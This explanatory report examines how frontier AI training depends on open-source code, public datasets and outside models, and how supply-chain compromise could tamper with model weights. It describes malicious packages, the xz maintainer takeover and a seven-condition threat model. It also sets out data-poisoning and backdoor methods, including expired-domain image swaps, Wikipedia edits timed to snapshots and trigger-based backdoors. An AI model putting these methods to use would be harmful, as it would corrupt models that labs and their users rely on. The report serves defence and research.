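# Open-source components in frontier AI training: dependence, compromise and defence

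## What a frontier training run takes from outside the lab

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that a program uses to predict and produce text. Training sets those numbers. Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They get some of what they need from outside. Their engineers install open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. They download public datasets, and some run other organisations' models to sort or write training text. The makers of these components are upstream of the labs that use them, and the labs are downstream.

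An attacker could therefore try to influence a frontier model without breaking into the lab, by corrupting something the lab downloads. Whether that could work depends on how a training run proceeds and how software reaches the lab.

The labs with the strongest models publish little about what their training runs take from outside. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes far more. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes, stage by stage, how NVIDIA trained a model with 550 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The model is an imperfect stand-in for those of the leading labs. NVIDIA claims that it is about as accurate as other open models, which is a weaker claim than frontier performance. NVIDIA also writes much of its own GPU software, and a lab with stronger models has less reason to use other developers' models. The report is therefore good evidence of what a run can take from outside, but weak evidence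 of what a closed lab does take.

### From web pages to a finished model

The first step is to gather data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes the rest only generally, as datasets, including source code, that third parties offer through public repositories and websites. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) also names Common Crawl, and adds specialised datasets from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where AI developers share models and data. Each company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. Both also run their own web crawlers, which collect pages written by people outside the company.

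The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish these summaries, and the format comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summaries give little detail. Developers need to identify a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data for its type of content, such as text or images, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group that grades the summaries, found that most providers name well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, though each version contains different pages. In AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* table, GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. A dataset's absence from a summary is weak evidence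 that the lab didn't use it. The template covers data, so a lab can complete it without naming any software.

Labs then filter the data, again using borrowed tools, to remove duplicates, junk and illegal material and keep what looks useful. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists Apache Spark as a typical open-source tool for cleaning data and Hugging Face's Tokenizers as one for splitting text into tokens. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, filtered web pages and synthetic text of the same kind supplied about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of training and 38% in the second. NVIDIA also added 173 billion tokens of fresh code from GitHub. Two of its legal datasets drew on collections of terms of service hosted on Hugging Face and Kaggle under what look like personal accounts.

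Labs also use other developers' models for some of the processing. NVIDIA used Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download, to write 5.4 million summaries of court cases and sort paragraphs of judicial opinions by function. OpenAI relies on its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 for synthetic data, but also reports using unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". Anthropic lists only types of model, such as speech-to-text, and AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) assessment marks it down for that.

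Pretraining uses most of the data. The model predicts the next token, the software measures the error, and an update adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. NVIDIA repeated this over 20 trillion tokens, first 15 trillion chosen for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. A run on this scale uses many GPUs, and Cesarano and Monperrus describe the layers of software beneath it: a framework such as PyTorch or JAX that holds the training logic, a library such as NVIDIA's NCCL that synchronises the GPUs' updates, drivers, and a container image, which bundles all of this so that every machine runs the same software. The lowest layer consists of kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. NVIDIA took its low-precision kernels from Transformer Engine, its own open-source library. A developer that wants the model to handle images or audio may also attach an encoder, a network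 already trained to turn them into numbers. The developer can train the encoder itself or download one.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training makes it useful. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers a smaller model in the family, divides post-training into fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists matching kinds of data and states that the training set includes datasets that anyone can download.

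The examples are prompts with good answers, and another model may have written the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. NVIDIA used open models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, code and science, according to its page for one of its models. In the EU summary it filed for Nemotron, NVIDIA lists DeepSeek-R1-0528 and several Qwen models as sources of synthetic data.

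In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This adds many components to a training run. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes 16 attempts per task, one engine to generate them and another to update the weights, and an environment of 2,847 training problems from past programming competitions, each with a program that checks the answer. Where no program can check the answer, a judge model can score it. The judge model listed in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has a name beginning "Qwen3-Nemotron", which suggests that NVIDIA built it on Alibaba's Qwen3. If so, the reward partly reflected preferences learned by an outside model.

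Labs run benchmarks during and after training, often with open-source test software such as HELM or lm-eval-harness. The results affect the final model indirectly, because labs use them to choose which weights to keep. NVIDIA, for example, saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) every 25 billion tokens, averaged groups of checkpoints in many different ways, and continued with one average that balanced knowledge, mathematics and code. A corrupted test suite could change that choice or hide earlier damage.

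### How a package gets to a lab's machine

Most outside code arrives as packages. SLSA, an industry specification for securing software supply chains, defines a package on its *Build* terminology page as a build output that someone distributes. A dependency is a package used to build something else.

A maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes to an open-source project or publish its releases, merges a change into the source code. An automated system called a CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery) then tests the code, builds the package and uploads it to a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. At the lab, an engineer or a script requests the package by name from a package manager, which picks a version and downloads it, along with any other packages it needs. Packages the lab's developers chose are called direct dependencies,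 and those included because another package needs them are called transitive dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus's sample of AI software has more than 11,000 transitive dependencies. Some packages run code as soon as they are installed.

The files may end up on a laptop, on a build server, or in the container image sent to the training cluster, and which one matters a great deal later.

Attackers have struck at many points on this route, and SLSA lists examples. A contractor slipped a malicious change into the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange. Intruders added two malicious changes to PHP's source through the project's own server. At SolarWinds, attackers planted an implant in the build system that altered each build. At Codecov, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the product. The source code was clean in both the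 SolarWinds and Codecov cases, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Checking for a valid signature may not help either. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that pipelines hold the credentials for registries and production clusters, and that a hijacked pipeline signs its malicious output just as it signs everything else.

### Vulnerabilities, compromised components and tampered models

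Writers on software security use "supply-chain vulnerability" for several different things, and the argument gets muddy unless they stay apart.

A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that causes harm only if someone exploits it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe one in TensorFlow, Google's training framework. Errors in the setup of its CI/CD pipeline would have let an attacker take over build machines and create malicious releases.

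A compromised component is one to which someone has added something malicious. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, using the same name as a genuine dependency of PyTorch's nightly test versions. The package manager installed the attacker's package instead of the genuine one, and the malicious package collected usernames, network addresses and files from the machine and sent them out. Smith and Ingram report no effect on any model.

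A tampered model is one whose weights came out different because someone interfered. The survey's example is an image classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when there is a yellow square on it. This is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The researchers produced it by poisoning, which means tampering with a model through its training data, and they did not need to change the software.

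Malicious packages and backdoored models are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. The phrase "malicious model" obscures this. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, but the danger was code in the model files that ran when someone loaded them, and the weights could have been ordinary.

Stealing secrets is also different from damaging integrity. SLSA defines integrity as protection against tampering or unauthorised modification at any stage of the software's life. Malware that copies a password does not change the model. The thief may use the password to change something later, but that takes a further step, and the lab can cancel the password before then. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers are moving from access and theft towards manipulating what AI systems output. Their own cases only partly support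 this, because torchtriton was theft and the stop sign example comes from a research paper.

Integrity is also harder to check in a model than in code. Engineers can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing the results bit by bit. But Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, because small variations in the order of arithmetic compound over millions of steps. A matching hash, a short fingerprint of a file, proves that nobody swapped the checkpoint after training, though it gives no evidence about what happened during training.

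### The seven conditions

For a compromised component to corrupt a frontier model, seven things have to be true.

1. Dependence: the lab uses the component.
2. Upstream compromise: an attacker gets malicious content into it before the lab fetches it.
3. Admission: the lab takes in the bad version, past whatever checks it has.
4. Reach: the content gets into the environment where training happens, or into the data that goes there.
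5. Effect: it changes the model in the way the attacker intended. A crashed run doesn't count, and neither does a slightly worse model.
6. Survival: the change is still there after later training.
7. Concealment: nobody notices in time to stop or undo it.

The attack fails if any one of the seven conditions fails, but the conditions are not independent, so it would be a mistake to estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. Once a lab has admitted a bad version of a library that belongs in its training image, that version is close to certain to reach the training run. A subtle change is easier to conceal but may be less likely to survive. The attacker can also try more than once, choosing from thousands of components, and needs only one to work.

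The same list applies to data and models with some adjustment. For a web page, upstream compromise may mean only that someone wrote the page, and admission means that it passed the filters. Reach then follows almost automatically, because the data is collected for training. When an outside model writes training examples, the bad content arrives in its outputs, and the model's own file may never reach the training cluster.

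### A malicious package on an engineer's laptop

An attack on open-source software can reach a lab's devices without touching a model. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* disclosed in May 2026 that malware from TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications, had affected two employees' devices. OpenAI depended on TanStack because its staff were using the library. The compromise happened upstream. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the attacker's code took over TanStack's release pipeline during a build, and the bad packages were released through it. OpenAI was partway through rolling out settings that would have blocked such a new package, but the two devices did not have them yet and admitted it.

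As far as anyone has shown, the chain stops there. The malware targeted credentials and took a limited number from internal code repositories that the two employees could open. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had altered its software, compromised its production systems or used the credentials to get further in. That is the company's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm, and its post doesn't mention training clusters. It is possible, but unproven, that the attack reached them. No sign of an effect on a model has been made public, so there is no known effect for later training to preserve. The attack did not stay hidden, because OpenAI detected it.

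The repositories also held OpenAI's app-signing certificates, which the company replaced. A thief might have used them to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. That would compromise the integrity of an app on someone's computer, but not the model's weights. OpenAI wrote of "a vulnerability introduced upstream", but the attackers had introduced malware.

The stolen credentials could still have mattered to training. If one of them had opened a repository of training code, and the attackers had used it before OpenAI cancelled it, they would have gained initial access that they could extend, as in an ordinary break-in. A library inside the training image offers a more direct route. It runs alongside the weights by design, so an attacker who gets a malicious release past the lab's checks can reach them without stealing any credentials.

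## Training software and the people who maintain it

Malicious code inside the training image can change a model by interfering with the arithmetic of training, and each layer of the software handles a different part of it. In its simplest form, the rule for adjusting a weight is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the model's error rises as a weight increases, and the learning rate sets the size of each update to that weight. Labs use more elaborate update rules, but most of the software on a training cluster still computes gradients, moves them between chips or applies them to the weights.

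### What each layer does

Engineers write the model in an array framework, a library for calculations on large grids of numbers. The two main ones are PyTorch and JAX. As the model processes text, the framework tracks each operation, then works backwards through them to get the gradients. Researchers at Meta created PyTorch in 2016, according to Meta's *How PyTorch unlocks AI research and productization at scale* (2025). Google makes JAX, along with small libraries that each do one job. *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025) lists them: Optax turns gradients into weight updates, Grain loads data, and Orbax saves checkpoints in runs that span tens of thousands of machines. A single command installs JAX, Optax, Orbax and a fourth library for defining models.

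A compiler then turns the framework's operations into instructions for the chip. Google's compiler, XLA, analyses the whole program and fuses operations so that the chip doesn't keep writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Engineers who want more speed write their own kernels in languages such as OpenAI's Triton, Google's Pallas or the open-source TileLang. For the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote fused kernels in TileLang to replace the vast majority of the hundreds of small PyTorch operations the design would otherwise have needed.

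Attention, the step in which the model weighs each token against the earlier ones, usually has its own kernels. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs of tokens to compare, and storing a result for every pair is difficult. FlashAttention processes the pairs in blocks inside the chip's fast memory, so it never stores the results for all of them at once.

No frontier model fits on one chip, so distributed-training libraries divide the work. In the most common scheme, groups of GPUs process different examples, and a communication library such as NCCL combines their gradients so that every group makes the same update. ZeRO saves memory by storing only a share of the update rule's records on each GPU. DeepSeek adapted ZeRO for Muon, a newer update rule that needs whole blocks of gradients at once. For much of the model, DeepSeek also rounds gradients to 16 bits before the GPUs exchange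 them, which halves the traffic. It then adds them at 32 bits so that errors don't accumulate. Because code in this layer alters gradients in normal operation, a reviewer would need to understand the numerics to tell harmless rounding from a harmful change.

Reinforcement learning adds an inference engine, software for generating text quickly. The best-known open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang, built to answer users' requests. In training, the engine generates the attempts that the lab then scores. The weight updates depend on this text, although the engine doesn't change the weights itself. When the engine and the training code compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, the mismatch introduces errors into the update. DeepSeek wrote kernels that give bit-for-bit identical results in pretraining, post-training and inference.

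According to NVIDIA's *Deep Learning Frameworks* page, PyTorch, JAX, vLLM and SGLang all rely on NVIDIA libraries such as NCCL and the matrix-multiplication library cuBLAS. A lab that moved from PyTorch to JAX but kept its NVIDIA chips would still depend on these libraries. NCCL is open source, but NVIDIA distributes cuBLAS as compiled files, so outsiders can't read its source.

### What each lab has disclosed

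OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists training software for two open-weight models: PyTorch, Triton kernels and the Flash Attention algorithms. Because the card names algorithms rather than a package, OpenAI may have used the public FlashAttention library or written its own version. The card doesn't cover the software behind the company's closed models. But OpenAI says it trained the open-weight models with reinforcement-learning techniques similar to those used for o3, a closed model, so the open and closed models probably share some tooling.

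Google DeepMind says it trained Gemini 3 Pro using JAX and ML Pathways. Pathways is Google's system for running one program across tens of thousands of chips and recovering when some fail. Google writes both, so the lab hardly depends on outsiders for its framework, although JAX is open source and anyone can propose changes to it.

The evidence on Anthropic is thinner and mostly second-hand. Iyer and Kilaru, who work at Google, say in a promotional post that Anthropic, xAI and Apple use JAX as one of the tools to build their models, though Google has little reason to misname such prominent users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) confirms that the company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and that it uses XLA on the TPUs. The programmer Simon Willison recognised JAX in the post's code samples. However, the postmortem is about answering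 users, so it does not establish what Anthropic uses for training. Lockwood's public notes, *JAX* (2025), list Anthropic among the companies that have disclosed using JAX, but only for inference.

The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis claims that Anthropic uses custom kernels throughout its training and inference on Trainium. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), from the same firm, claims that most of the training and inference infrastructure for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 runs on TPUs and Trainium. If these claims are right, NVIDIA's libraries matter less to Anthropic and Google than the number of frameworks built on them suggests.

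xAI used JAX to train Grok-1, according to Lockwood, but that model is several generations old. The PyTorch project also names xAI among SGLang's supporters, without saying whether xAI trains with it. Meta's use of PyTorch in its own training is a safe inference, since Meta founded the project and describes it as a tool for both research and products.

DeepSeek has published the most about its software. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a training framework that the company carried over from its previous model, and DeepGEMM, its own open-source matrix library, which it used in place of cuBLAS. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an inference system that runs mostly on kernels from DeepSeek's own libraries. DeepSeek isn't representative, because it publishes its engineering and has put unusual effort into writing its own software.

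| Developer | Training software | Source | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PyTorch, Triton, Flash Attention (gpt-oss) | Its own model card | Closed models |
| Google DeepMind | JAX, ML Pathways (Gemini 3 Pro) | Its own model card | Supporting packages |
| Anthropic | JAX, among other tools | Iyer and Kilaru, of Google | Which other tools, and for which models |
| xAI | JAX (Grok-1) | Lockwood | Current models |
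| Meta | PyTorch | Inference from its role as founder | Which models, and what else |
| DeepSeek | Own framework, TileLang, DeepGEMM (V4) | Its own technical report | Full list of packages |

Lockwood found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all name Apache Spark, the data-cleaning tool, in advertisements for data-platform jobs. This is decent evidence that each company runs Spark somewhere, but weaker evidence about any particular training run, because an advertisement lists the skills a team would like and may describe work on customer analytics or billing.

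The postmortem also shows how a fault in shared code can change a model's behaviour. In late August 2025 Anthropic changed the code that picks Claude's next word, which triggered a bug in XLA that a workaround from December 2024 had been hiding. A shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug came and went with unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't capture the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company rolled back the change and worked with the XLA team on a fix.

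That bug was accidental, and it affected Claude's answers, not its weights. An attacker would find it much harder to make a particular change in a trained model than to cause random errors. Still, the lab had adopted a compiler it didn't write, the compiler produced some wrong results, and the lab's usual tests didn't catch them.

DeepSeek has a partial defence against tampered training software. It designed its TileLang kernels so that engineers can check their output, bit for bit, against hand-written versions of the same calculation. A tampered kernel would fail that comparison if the test covered inputs that trigger the tampering. DeepSeek also made its training kernels deterministic, so that they add numbers in the same order every time. This qualifies the claim by Cesarano and Monperrus that training is inherently impossible to reproduce. A developer with deterministic kernels could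 in principle repeat part of a run and compare the weights, but it would need to use clean software for the repeat, because the same corrupted library would produce the same corrupted weights.

### A reference stack of 392 million lines

These disclosures are far from complete, and no leading lab is known to have published a list of every package it uses. In 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, estimated how long such a list might be.

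They began with the roles that AI software has to fill, such as scheduling training jobs or storing models. They used a language model to help list candidate projects for each role, and kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog or a paper about a system, documented its use in production. They then checked that every role had at least one project and selected a specific released version of each. The final list had 48 projects.

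The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and have 11,508 transitive ones. The chosen projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the inherited packages contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many. The total is about 392 million lines.

This is a reference stack, and no lab has said that it runs this combination. The paper describes it as "representative rather than exhaustive". It is too broad for a training run in some ways, because it includes software for serving models and searching documents that a training cluster may not need. About 51 million of the 82.6 million chosen lines of code belong to general infrastructure, such as containers, monitoring and build systems. A lab may run much of this software on separate machines.

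The count is too low in other ways. The study didn't trace the transitive dependencies of projects written in C and C++, the languages of much low-level software. Its map of how the projects connect also leaves out what package managers don't track, such as GPU drivers and the Linux kernel. A lab's private code would add to the count.

The number of lines of code matters less for deliberate attacks than for accidental flaws. A bug in a function that nobody calls does no harm, but malware can run when a package is installed or loaded, even if the lab never uses the function it installed the package for. Exposure to deliberate attacks is better measured by the number of packages, or the number of people who can publish new versions of them.

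### How few people a project can depend on

In software engineering, a project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would stall it. One common way to estimate it is to identify who knows each file well, usually from who wrote it, and then remove people one by one, starting with those who know the most files, until more than half the files have nobody left who knows them. The number of people removed is the estimated bus factor.

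Contributor counts are a poor substitute for the bus factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would leave more than half of a project's files without an expert. PyTorch reported in 2025 that SGLang had over 300 contributors, but that count is compatible with very different bus factors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the project has 1,000 files. If one engineer is the only person who knows 300 of them and a second is the only person who knows another 250, losing both would leave 550 files without an expert. The bus factor would then be two, however many other people contributed. If the only experts were four people who each knew every file, it would be four.

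A short author list can also understate how many people could maintain a library. DeepSeek credits FlashMLA, the library that holds its attention kernel, to two people, Li and Liu. Its bus factor would be at most two if only they understood it, but colleagues who aren't credited may be able to take over.

The bus factor measures how many people a project would have to lose before it stalled, not how secure it is, and a high one can even reduce security. A project with one exhausted maintainer is vulnerable to an attacker who offers to help, but if 50 people can each publish a release, an attacker has 50 accounts to target. Adding maintainers makes a project safer mainly if a second person has to approve each change and each release, so that nobody can publish alone.

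People who worry that AI "depends on a handful of projects" may mean different things. One is that many labs rely on the same code, so one bad release could harm many of them. The labs appear to be split between PyTorch and JAX, but both frameworks rely on the same NVIDIA libraries when they run on NVIDIA chips. Another is that a project can have few maintainers even when it has many users and contributors, as in the SGLang illustration.

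A project's developers can also be concentrated at one employer. Google's engineers develop XLA, so Anthropic turned to them when the compiler malfunctioned. A single employer can require secure laptops, review by colleagues and background checks, which volunteers scattered across the world cannot easily do. But one break-in at that employer could expose the whole project. SGLang's developers appear to be spread across more employers. Its 21 listed supporters include NVIDIA, AMD, xAI, LinkedIn and Stanford, although some supporters may only use the software.

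### How the xz attacker became a maintainer

Most defences rely on the maintainer being honest. The attacker who compromised xz Utils, a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes, was one of its maintainers. Lasse Collin had looked after the tools for years, largely alone and unpaid, before the attacker joined him.

In late 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, ordinary patches. In the spring of 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow, and pressed Collin to hand over some of the work. He replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project, that he had long-term mental health problems, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of that year Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and in March 2023 the account published its first release.

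In February 2024, more than two years after the first patch, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive that Linux distributors download but not in the public source repository, so reading the repository alone would not have revealed it. On affected systems, the holder of a secret key could run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

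Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024. He was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that SSH logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then the compromised version had reached test editions of Debian and Fedora but few production systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the same people ran the accounts that pressured Collin.

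Account security and signatures would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker held a genuine account and had authority to publish. Comparing the release with a package rebuilt from the public repository could have exposed the difference. A second reviewer might also have helped, but the attacker had spent two years winning over the project's only other active maintainer.

The xz backdoor matters to AI training because of how the attacker gained trust. The backdoor itself targeted remote login and would not have affected training computations. Python's standard library uses xz code to read compressed files, so xz may well be present in a training image even if nobody on the training team has heard of it. xz is written in C, and the KTH count didn't follow the transitive dependencies of C projects. An attacker would probably find it hard to become a release manager of PyTorch or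 JAX this way, since large companies employ many of the people who run them. A small library several steps down the dependency chain, run by one tired volunteer, is a more realistic target.

### Scrutiny and private forks

Shared code seems to make an attacker's work easier, because the attacker can compromise one project and wait for several labs to download it instead of breaking into each lab. Defenders of open source answer that more people also inspect widely used code. The xz backdoor is evidence for both views. An outsider found it within about five weeks of its release, while using an affected system for something else, and he could investigate because the code was open. But reviewers had missed it, and he might have missed it too if it had run half a second faster.

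That kind of luck would help less against tampering with a training run. Users notice slow logins, crashes and strange network traffic, but a library that nudged some gradients in the wrong direction might cause none of these. To catch it, someone would have to compare its arithmetic with that of a trusted version, as DeepSeek does with its kernels, and most users of a package have no reason to. Popularity therefore protects decently against clumsy malware but less well against subtle numerical changes. Obscure packages get the least protection, because few people read their code even when millions of computers run it. PyTorch's popularity didn't prevent the torchtriton attack on its test versions.

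Some developers reduce their exposure by keeping a private fork, a separate copy of a project that they change themselves. DeepSeek's inference engine began as an early fork of vLLM, and the company has since customised it heavily. SemiAnalysis reports that other workloads on Amazon's Trainium chips run a private fork of vLLM. A bad release of the original project doesn't enter a fork until someone merges it, and by then other users may have found the problem.

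The delay also applies to security fixes, and the more a fork differs from the original, the more work each merge takes. Outsiders can't inspect a private fork, so its owner has to do all the checking. A fork also protects only the project the lab has copied. The packages that project depends on still come from outside unless the lab copies those too.

A lab that writes its own training software can still depend on open-source projects. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library and most PyTorch operations with its own kernels. But it wrote those kernels in TileLang, which an outside community helps develop. The code that launches the kernels is built on part of TVM, another open-source project. DeepSeek also added Z3, a theorem prover that Microsoft created, to check the compiler's integer arithmetic.

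## Datasets and pretrained parts built into the model

A lab that writes all its own training software could still train on text that strangers wrote. An attacker doesn't need a maintainer's account or malicious code to poison that text. Some developers also start from weights that another organisation trained.

### Crawls, corpora and open training sets

OpenAI and Anthropic both name Common Crawl as a source, and most public text corpora are filtered versions of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the Allen Institute for AI's corpus, and 100% of those in FineWeb and DCLM, two other widely used corpora. A lab that mixes all three still gets nearly all of those documents from Common Crawl, though filtered in three different ways.

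In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical filtering pipeline, which extracts the main text from each page, identifies the language, applies rules about features such as symbols and punctuation, and removes near-duplicates. They ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through copies of the public pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of them and DCLM's kept 0.2%, partly because only 28.1% of the sample was in English.

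A curated corpus is a fixed copy, so a website owner can't change it after publication. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, also includes the address and collection date of every snippet, so a lab can remove text from a website that turns out to be malicious. Checking the old text against the live page is harder. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had barred Common Crawl from those same resources by August 2025.

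Live sources have the opposite problem. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a website or data supplier can change its content or cleaning methods without issuing anything like a new version number. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS let a lab freeze a snapshot so it knows exactly what it trained on, but the snapshot also preserves any poisoned data.

The code in training datasets comes from repositories, either directly, as with the GitHub code NVIDIA collected for Nemotron 3 Ultra, or through collections such as The Stack. Anyone can create a repository, so an attacker can supply code without compromising someone else's repository.

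Labs can also download instruction sets for fine-tuning, such as the Allen Institute's Dolci, which covers areas including chat and safety. These sets are far smaller than a web crawl, so a single bad example makes up a larger share of the data, and labs use them late, when less training remains to reduce its effect. Reinforcement-learning sets can include answer-checking programs, as NVIDIA's competition problems did, and someone could alter one of those programs to reward wrong solutions without changing the problem text. A lab would miss the change if it reviewed the set only as data and didn't also review the programs as code.

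Technical reports vary in how much of this they disclose. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), on two image-and-text models from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, names most of the models' public image sources. The developers began with more than 10 billion image-text pairs from LAION, DataComp, DFN, Wukong and web searches, and took web pages with both text and images from MINT, MMC4 and OmniCorpus. They describe their 50 million instruction examples only by type. They reviewed every open-source dataset for overlap with public benchmarks, but a poisoned example that doesn't overlap with a benchmark could easily pass that review.

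### Two ways to poison a public dataset

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses from which the images can be downloaded. LAION-5B lists about five billion addresses with captions. It leaves out the images themselves because they would fill hundreds of terabytes and belong to other people. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the images again, perhaps years after the maintainers collected them.

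Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could use that gap. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and anyone who then buys one can put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content. The attacker can't change the caption, which is fixed in the list.

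The researchers found that 0.71% of the 408 million images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of the 747 million in COYO-700M were listed at URLs on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of either dataset for $60 a year, which is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M or 75,000 in COYO-700M. The researchers also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images.

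They then tested the effect on their own computers by swapping 1,000 of LAION-400M's images for poisoned ones and training an image encoder on the result. In 60% of cases the encoder assigned a chosen picture to the attacker's category. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time. A poisoned image list can therefore produce a tampered encoder, which other developers may later download as a finished part.

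The paper's other attack, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, depends on timing. Volunteers revert most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots. If a bad edit is live when the snapshot reaches the page, it stays in that snapshot even after volunteers revert it. English Wikipedia began its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in numerical order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore use the previous snapshot to predict when the next one would reach an article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

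Allowing for other uncertainty, an attacker could expect to place an edit within an hour of the copy, and about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and up to 25.3% in some other languages. They made no edits themselves, and said that rate limits and bans would probably keep a real attacker from poisoning nearly as many.

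Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison data. In one dataset, a reseller was serving advertisements in place of pictures, but they found nothing malicious there or in LAION-400M.

### What dataset maintainers changed

A cryptographic hash of each original picture protects against swaps by letting the downloader discard anything that doesn't match. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that generated about three quarters of the traffic they saw.

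Checking images against their original hashes discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Website owners often resize and recompress images, which changes the hashes. Strict checking would discard 1.8 million images that were probably almost all harmless, so a developer who wants as much data as possible has a reason to skip it. Three datasets released after the paper's first version, including a version of MMC4, had no hashes at all.

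Zhipu's use of LAION and MMC4 shows why this still matters. The steps it lists for cleaning captioned images cover size, duplicates and whether the picture fits the caption. The caption check should catch crude swaps, because the attacker cannot change the caption. It is less likely to stop a picture designed to pass it, and the list includes no hash check.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed either copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot while trusted moderators clean it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the schedule.

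Finding bad data doesn't undo the harm once models have been trained on it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. By then developers had trained many image generators on the dataset or on models derived from it, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all of these generators.

### Poison in web text since 2025

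Neither remedy protects Common Crawl much, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no moderators. Zhang and colleagues provide direct evidence that people now deliberately feed it bad text. Some website owners who object to AI training use Poison Fountain, a service that sends crawlers text and code with planted errors. Others use tarpits such as Nepenthes, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time.

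Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched over 443 million FineWeb documents and found one Nepenthes page. These numbers are tiny, and the tools' own developers ran all three sites, but the findings show that hostile text from a stranger's website can enter a corpus that anyone can download for training.

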